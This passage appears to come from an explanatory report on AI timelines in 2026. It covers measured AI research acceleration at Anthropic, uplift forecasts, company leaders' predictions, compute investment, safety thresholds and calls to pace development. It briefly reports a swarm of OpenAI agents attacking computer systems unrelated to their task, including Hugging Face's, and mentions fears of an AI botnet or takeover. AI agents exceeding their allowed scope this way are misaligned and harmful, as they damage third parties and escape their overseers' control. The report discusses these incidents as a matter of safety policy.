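The inputs are very uncertain. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4x on average, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. The gain above 1x had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the staff had just begun to use Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the company's usual trend. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by treating the model as if it had arrived when the trend predicted, which lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months.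 A METR study found much lower uplifts, of 1.04x to 1.2x, and Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Doublings to reach 20x | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 2.7 | May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 3.5 months | 8.9 | March 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 8.9 | April 2030 |

The dates span three years. Small differences in uplift change the date most when the uplift is close to 1x, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Few programmers would notice the difference between 1.04x and 1.2x, but at five months per doubling, that difference moves the date by almost a year.

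The requirement affects the forecast date much less. Kokotajlo set it at 20x, although the group's full model puts it at 32x in the median case, because companies can also let AI do a job less efficiently than a person would. Using 32x would delay his date by less than four months. This lower sensitivity is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where the range of plausible requirements moved the date by almost four years.

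Lifland and colleagues also made a forecast from revenue. They extrapolated how the leading AI company's revenue rises with the ability of its models, then guessed how much it would earn when it had an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo was struck that revenue, uplift and time horizons all gave him basically the same date. He had chosen the inputs for all three, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The group admitted it might have picked numbers that confirmed its existing views, although its members tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his inputs for it.

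### How much AI helps programmers

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 experiment, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

The tools have improved a lot since then, and METR's later result of a 1.04x to 1.2x speedup is probably too low. Lifland and colleagues report that METR thinks people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. This kind of experiment therefore gets harder to run as AI gets more useful.

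Staff surveys probably have the opposite bias. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

The amount of code people produce is easier to count. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality. METR's Thomas Kwa tried to convert the increase in code into an increase in researchers' productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, every standard economic model he tried gives an increase of more than 2x. Some of his colleagues disagreed. His assumption about the value of a line is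 doubtful because AI can make code longer with almost no effort.

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "productive". AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt explained one of them in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In this sense, a 4x uplift means AI helps as much as if every employee did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level. Somebody who now writes a program in a quarter of the time could still honestly answer "4x" to a survey.

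### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the results of an investigation that did not depend on people's estimates of their own productivity. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models free of charge. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

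The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, for which METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

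Unreleased models are important to this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. Including the latest internal models made that explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI had found that several measures of progress accelerated earlier, apparently because companies had started to train reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up at Anthropic, "perhaps ≈80%", but said this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other influences had probably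 contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors, which is a plausible motive. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions, and that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

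An earlier disclosure shows why access to the private figures matters. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the figure was so close to two. A factor of two also matters under Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

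### What a doubled pace requires

Researchers have to become much more than twice as productive to double the pace of AI progress, because progress also comes from more computing power, and only algorithmic progress had sped up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The figure is 3 if algorithms normally account for half of all progress, since $0.5 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$, and 2.5 if they account for two-thirds.

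Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. In Cotra's simple model the two are equally important:

$$\text{pace of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experimental compute}}$$

Tripling the pace with the same computing power therefore takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures, Cotra estimated that it would take four to nine times as much. She then raised her estimate to about ten times, because a company that makes discoveries faster also runs out of easy ones faster. On her estimate, AI would have to let researchers do ten days' work in a day, which Anthropic probably could not have achieved by hiring any number of people.

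The result is very sensitive to METR's measurement. If the overall speed-up is 1.4, which is the figure for all developers, the same model requires a labour uplift of only about three.

### From METR's estimate to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment came out, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate gives about the same answer. In August, even their model with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

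All the forecasters in the group now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which would let a company do without human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could do practically all office work, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of SAR before 2029, and the uplift formula, using his inputs, had given May 2028 for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone.

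Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
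| Use a simplified feedback model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The straight-line extrapolation uses a deliberately cautious assumption about feedback, that the recent pace continues but does not increase. Davidson's model assumes that improvements in software alone can keep accelerating, which many people doubt. The dates are close together, but they mostly depend on METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures about itself, so an error in either would shift several dates at once.

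Lifland and colleagues got the earliest date by keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median of these runs, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September. This is hard to reconcile with METR's tests, in which its staff found none of the AIs' designs for new evaluations useful. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later, because growth from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November was slower than in most of the runs they had first kept.

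Filtering also treats the 1.7 as a fact. When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong, but so may the observation. Suppose a forecaster thinks that METR would reach such a finding with 80% probability if the speed-up were real, and with 10% probability if it were not. Starting from 4%, the chance that it is real becomes

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.8}{0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.1} = 25\%.$$

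Someone who had little trust in the model and started at 15% would end up at 59%. These inputs are invented, and a forecaster who trusts METR more would get a higher number. But a reader who can't see most of the evidence has reason to revise their estimate only partially.

Some prominent people outside the group also revised their views. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible takeover by AIs within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano is warning about how soon AIs could take control, while Patel is predicting when they will reach a level of ability, so the two forecasts are not comparable. Christiano's warning could be justified even if a takeover within a year is unlikely.

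Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Assuming no slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks the people who changed their dates in November should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already been saying much the same thing. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 a speed-up factor of at least 1.5. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

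### Tadepalli on experiments and uplift

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter Beyond Imitation, at first largely endorsed METR's findings. Two weeks later, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he explained why he had become less comfortable with them.

He noticed that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments. According to one of Greenblatt's models, if computing power for experiments was at twice its usual trend, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Cotra's simpler model gives about the same result, between 1.2 and 1.3. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very probably did increase its computing power for experiments, because experiments become more valuable when researchers can get more out of them. He expects this increase to explain about as much of the acceleration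 as AI's help does.

This is a good objection to the 80%. In Cotra's model, doubling the computing power for experiments halves the labour uplift needed to double the pace, from between 4 and 9 to between 2 and 4.5. AI arguably still deserves some of the credit if it was the reason for running more experiments. But the distinction matters for a forecast because AI's help may keep growing as models improve, while a company that keeps doubling its experiments relative to the trend will soon run short of chips.

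Tadepalli also doubts that uplift at Anthropic can be as large as its staff report. The highest figure, 12x in October, came from informal Slack polls that people answered with emoji. METR gave these polls little weight, but Cotra had pointed out that they agreed well with her estimate of ten. Tadepalli tested a lower figure, 7x. He calculated that if it were correct, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental compute, than go without the latest models.

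The 98% follows if a team's speed rises only with the square root of its size, because people get in each other's way. Making the team seven times as fast would then take 49 times as many people, so with AI one person in 49, or about 2% of the team, could match the old pace. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject such a trade.

The 12x figure is also doubtful because, if the benefit kept doubling every 3.5 months, it would reach Kokotajlo's threshold of 20x by January 2027. An Automated Coder might conceivably arrive that soon, but METR had just found that AI could do little on its own in the most important parts of training. More likely, the staff were thinking of the tasks where AI helps most. Tadepalli says he might have made the same mistake. He wrote his first analysis in eight hours instead of a full working week, but that 5x speed-up applied to only one burst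 of work.

Tadepalli prefers a survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, in which researchers said what they would give up to use the newest models instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Under the same square-root rule, losing 40% of the staff slows a team by a factor of $1/\sqrt{0.6} \approx 1.3$, which implies that the newest models speed up a team by about 1.3x compared with GPT-5.2. In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of 1.3x speeds up overall progress by only 10 to 12%.

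This question is better than a poll that asks for a speedup multiple, because it makes people think about what they would lose. But it compares the newest models with GPT-5.2, itself a capable coding model, rather than with no AI, so the 1.3x leaves out what GPT-5.2 already contributed. The figure also describes OpenAI, not Anthropic. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift was higher than 1.3x, but does not think it was much higher.

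### The step beyond AI research

METR's assessment of Anthropic covers only AI research, but the forecast of TED-AI before 2028 also requires the step from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli argues that people who forecast late dates mostly doubt this step. They expect it to depend on things outside the AI companies, such as collecting data in fields where nobody has recorded how experts work, so METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds even if the findings are entirely right.

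Mowshowitz gives the usual reply that a company with a SAR would use it to build better AI and so reach TED-AI quickly. This reply works for any obstacle that a better algorithm can remove, including AI's need for so many examples, but it is less convincing for jobs where the results of a decision take years to appear. Lifland and colleagues' range of 35 to 65% allows for considerable delay, but nearly all the evidence that moved their TED-AI forecast was about the earlier step.

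### Naam on task lengths at work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the forecasts with how AI agents perform inside AI companies. He used figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks in their own research to calculate the agents' 80% horizon, then compared it with the horizon that METR's measurements would imply for a model with the same ECI score. The implied horizon was 33 times as long as the actual one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

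For the best models on 1 September, extrapolating from METR's data gave 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The agents' reliable range at work was therefore only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. (These ratios are larger because they compare the companies' figures with the best model anywhere, so the 33 and 41 are fairer.)

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI improved as fast on real work as on METR's tasks, at about four months per doubling, it would follow the same trend about 20 months later. However, Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted, which would make the delay longer every month.

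Naam's critics replied that ECI may be a poor way to match models to horizons, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks could account for much of the gap. Suppose a model's 80% horizon on METR's curve is a fifth of its 50% horizon when every task is possible. If 15% of tasks are instead impossible, whatever their length, the model has to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall, and its measured 80% horizon falls to a fifth of its original value. If 19% are impossible, it falls to about 1/32 of its original value, which is nearly the whole gap that Naam found at OpenAI.

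An 80% horizon is therefore an unreliable measure of real work, because some requests are always hopeless. AI looks much better when measured by its success rate on tasks of a fixed length. Using OpenAI's data, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Results depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

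Impossible tasks cannot explain the slow growth, though, if their share stays the same, because they then shorten the horizon by the same factor in June and in October and leave the doubling time unchanged. The growth rate is therefore the stronger part of Naam's case, although four months at one company is a short record. The reply about Anthropic is impossible to judge because the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam considers this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

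Naam's evidence applies less directly to the November forecasts than to the older ones, because most of the new methods do not use time horizons. It still makes very high uplifts harder to believe. An agent that fails at half of its three-hour tasks can save people a lot of time, but someone has to find the failures. OpenAI had already cautioned in a September report that overall progress would probably not keep up with measures such as the amount of code or the number of experiments.

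### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind measured its own pace and found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

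Tadepalli thinks DeepMind's recent success is evidence against AI greatly speeding up AI research. DeepMind's latest Gemini models narrowed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, though many observers, including Tadepalli, had assumed those two companies would stay ahead because their stronger internal models would speed up their research. He grants that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models. A company can also catch up by copying ideas or spending more, so DeepMind's progress shows only that an advantage in AI help has not yet been decisive.

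The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in late November that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains. This gives a different impression from the October measurement, but both accounts could be true. AI may have sped up progress between October and the interview. It could also have kept progress steady while new discoveries became harder to find, which would make it a major factor without a faster pace. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the effect, so the October measurement is better evidence of how fast DeepMind was moving.

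## Dates from company leaders, and what companies do about them

Outside forecasters rely on the figures AI companies choose to publish. Company leaders see all the figures, and several often give dates for advanced AI, though they rarely show a calculation. They also decide how much computing power to buy and when to hold a model back, so their expectations affect what happens.

### What five leaders have predicted

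The table covers Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, xAI founder Elon Musk, and Yann LeCun, a sceptic who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025.

| Leader | When | Target | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | May 2023 | AI above expert level in most fields | "Conceivable" within ten years |
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possible in "a few thousand days" |
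| Altman | February 2026 | Early versions of superintelligence | Perhaps "a couple of years" |
| Amodei | August 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated person for an hour of conversation | Possible in two or three years |
| Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" | As early as 2026, perhaps much later |
| Amodei | January 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Possible in one to two years, perhaps much later |
| Hassabis | May 2023 | AGI | A few years, maybe within a decade |
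| Hassabis | March 2025 | AGI | Five to ten years |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AGI | 50% chance by the end of the decade |
| Musk | March 2024 | AI smarter than any one person; than all people combined | 2025; 2029 |
| Musk | December 2024 | The same | End of 2025; 2027 or 2028 |
| Musk | January 2026 | The same | 2026 or 2027; 2030 or 2031 |
| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | "Several years if not a decade", perhaps much longer |

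Altman's dates for superintelligence have moved earlier. In September 2024 he wrote that it was possible in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and four thousand is September 2035. At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, he said he thought we might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). That means about 2028, although "early versions" may also be easier to achieve.

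He added that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration," he said, as quoted by Sharma in *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*. Like Kurzweil's comparison of computers with all human brains, this claim is about total capacity, so a huge number of mediocre AI systems could make it true.

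Altman has become more cautious about how soon AI will change the economy. According to the French article *Je pense que j'avais tort, nous avons tous été trop ambitieux*, he expected rapid disruption once GPT-4 arrived in 2023, but admitted in August 2026 that it had not happened. He blamed the economy's inertia, not the technology. In December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*), but he also found it hard to judge what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly.

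Amodei avoids the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead, which *The Adolescence of Technology* describes as a system that does everything a person can do through a computer, more skilfully than the most capable humans, and works alone for hours, days or weeks. This definition is at least as demanding as TED-AI. His dates are mostly the earliest he considers realistic, so readers who treat them as medians will overestimate his confidence. Anthropic went further in March 2025, telling the American government that it *expected* powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

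Hassabis's date has moved least, and he is the only leader in the table to attach a probability. He also uses a strict standard for AGI, which requires all human cognitive abilities, including scientific invention. Musk's date for AI smarter than any one person has moved from 2025 to 2026 or 2027, so it was still only a year or two away almost two years after he first gave it.

LeCun pointed out in October 2024 that his estimate of "several years if not a decade" did not contradict Altman's few thousand days. But he thought it could take much longer, because in AI it almost always does. They disagree more about the method. In 2025 LeCun said that scaling up language models would never produce human-level AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic have bet on scaling them.

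### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. He also warned that the company might "totally fail".

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. By its definition, a research intern is a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of them long enough to occupy a skilled person for several days. The company gave several figures for mid-August:

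- Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation.
- The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days that is $150,000.
- The top tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day.

None of these figures shows that the system meets the definition. If an agent spends eight hours on a job a person could do in one, that still counts as a full agent-workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes a similar point, that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

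OpenAI's data on how often agents succeed are more relevant but less impressive. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successes on four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's definition of an automated research intern doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that only occasionally finishes a three-day task could satisfy it. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published its own assessment.

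OpenAI probably met the goal as it defined it, but the definition is so loose that the company could hardly have missed unless agents had stopped improving. To its credit, OpenAI published the intervention rate and acknowledged that people still set priorities and judge results. The claim would have been much easier to assess if an outside evaluator had tested the agents on a fixed set of three-day tasks with a required success rate.

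OpenAI kept the March 2028 date and reported "strong progress" towards it. The automated researcher it describes would work under human supervision, so it is probably an easier milestone than a SAR, which needs no human colleagues. Yet in November the AI Futures Project, an outside group, gave 2027 as the likely year for a SAR, which implies faster progress than OpenAI's published target.

### A contract that depended on AGI

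For several years, the date of AGI could have been worth billions of dollars to OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, its rights covered only technology developed before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, which OpenAI's charter defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Information later reported that the companies had also agreed to define AGI as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

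The clause gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute any declaration. OpenAI reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, so if revenue were $50 billion a year, ending the payments a year sooner would save OpenAI $10 billion.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, but the revenue payments would still stop once the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached. OpenAI could no longer decide alone, but the panel would still have had to apply a definition that leaves a lot of room for judgement.

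The companies changed the contract again in April 2026, so that the payments run until 2030 regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieves. This was sensible, because lawyers can't easily enforce a deadline that depends on a term with as many meanings as "AGI". When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it announced the beginning of the "AGI era", as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported. Three days later it claimed only to have an AI research intern. Under the old contract, investors would have had to ask whether the first announcement was a legal declaration of AGI.

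### Buying computing power on a forecast

A data centre takes a year or more to build, so companies have to order computing power before they know how much they can sell. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the industry's investment in 2026 at about $600 billion. He estimates that the data centres must bring in about $600 billion a year to give investors a good return, because chips wear out. In July he expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year.

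Wiblin does not think the investment needs superintelligence to pay off, since a couple more years of growth at the current rate might be enough. The spending therefore depends more on when revenue arrives than on when AGI does. Still, companies that expect AI to be much more useful in 2028 have a reason to build much more in 2026.

Amodei explained the danger on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, but growth of fivefold a year would give

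$$10 \times 5^2 = \$250 \text{ billion.}$$

A company that had ordered enough computing power for the expected trillion dollars in revenue would earn only a quarter of that and go bankrupt. So Amodei would not buy that much, although he thought powerful AI might be only a year or two away. (Revenue has since grown very fast, reaching an annualised $47 billion in May, according to Wiblin.) Outsiders can learn more about Amodei's uncertainty from his purchasing decisions than from his public dates, because the company would lose money if he were wrong.

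### Safety thresholds for automated research

Companies also have policies that require stronger safeguards once AI can do a certain amount of AI research. These policies set conditions rather than dates, but a company has to guess when AI will meet them to have the safeguards ready. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 had one threshold for AI that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one for AI that dramatically accelerates progress.

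The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, had two tests for its highest level of AI self-improvement. One was a superhuman AI research scientist, and the other was AI progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. At that level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

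A fivefold pace is far beyond the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic. If algorithms account for half of normal progress, algorithms would have to improve nine times as fast, because $0.5 + 0.5 \times 9 = 5$. In Cotra's simple model, that would take 81 times as much labour with the same computing power for experiments. A company could transform the field by reaching a threefold or fourfold pace and still not meet this test. It might meet the test of a superhuman scientist sooner, but that test requires more judgement.

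In August, early evidence that Astra might have reached the framework's top level for hacking led OpenAI to restrict the model to more secure research environments. The following week, computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but researchers moved work to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. A limit on one model may therefore do little to slow a company down unless it also covers the computing power it frees.

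### The call to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Clark compared the industry to a car with no brake pedal, according to Quartz (2026). In July, more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement on pacing the technology. They called on Washington to support an international effort to build the necessary tools, but did not yet ask any company to slow down, Fortune (2026) reported.

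In January, Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

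Amodei worried that in six to twelve months (between March and September 2027), a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast concerns one dangerous ability, which could arrive well before AI matches people at everything else.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, but the limits would require other companies to join and probably government support. Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the risks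 from the weaker models of that time.

His rivals disagreed about who should set the pace, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Altman agreed that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", but said it would still be rapid. OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that each company should ensure its own safety, and that legal liability already gave it a reason to. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, wanted no new laws. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

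The September call came before METR's assessment and the short forecasts of November, so it was not a response to them. Later that month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. In December, Altman said his confidence that nothing would go wrong with full self-improvement was "not super-high", and he called for "limits about how fast and how far that is allowed to go".

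Amodei's and Altman's proposals are now much closer to each other than to Zuckerberg's or Huang's. But nobody has proposed a number, which makes it easy to agree to a limit in principle. If METR is right, a limit of twice the historical pace would already affect Anthropic, while a limit of five times that pace would not affect anyone yet.

### Do leaders gain from short dates?

Critics argue that company leaders give early dates because they benefit from them. An investor will pay more for a company that may soon automate most office work than for one that may do so in 2050. Altman announced the 2026 and 2028 goals on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital, as *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* notes. Early dates can also help companies recruit, since a researcher who thinks the next two years will be decisive has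 a reason to join now.

Warnings about AI can also help a company commercially. When Amodei called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time without losing commercial advantage. A rule that slows every company equally would help whichever one is ahead by preserving the current order. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also saw a commercial side to the September debate, because spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch.

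These incentives do not explain the dates very well. Hassabis has many of the same incentives as Altman but gives later dates. In 2011, when DeepMind was a year old and had almost nothing to sell, Shane Legg, who founded it with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the mean of his forecast. LeCun also has an interest, because he left Meta to start a company based on different methods, and investors have more reason to fund it if language models are a dead end.

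The leaders also know things that outsiders do not, such as how well unreleased models perform and how much of their companies' research is already done by AI. METR's November assessment broadly supported Amodei's September claim that progress had sped up, which most outsiders could not check at the time. This knowledge is a good reason to listen to leaders about the next several months, but a weaker reason to trust them about 2030, because internal data do not show whether the trend will continue until then.

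Company leaders seem to face little penalty for wrong public forecasts, so the risk of being wrong may do little to discourage exaggeration. Musk expected AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, yet his company xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026. Most leaders also say "could" or "may", which makes it hard to hold them to a date.

A statement is weak evidence if the speaker would probably have made it anyway. Suppose that a leader would announce AGI within two years with 80% probability if it really were that close, and with 60% probability if it were not. Someone who started at 30% should then move only to

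$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.6} \approx 36\%.$$

Decisions that set a company back are better evidence of what its leaders believe than the dates they give. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, losing training time while competing closely with other companies. That suggests its leaders took the danger seriously, although they were responding to an incident, not a forecast.

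## How governments have responded to predicted dates

Governments have more use for forecasts than companies do, because laws and treaties take years to agree and the European Union fixes most of its budget seven years at a time. But governments have rarely adopted a date. Most official documents discuss the pace of AI in general terms or set out several scenarios. In 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, named a specific year, and scientists soon asked her to retract it.

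### An American race with no finishing date

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, MeriTalk reported. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that surpasses anything China has created.

The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is higher, because an AI could match ordinary people at everything and still be worse than the best human at most things. The programme might therefore meet the first standard years before the second.

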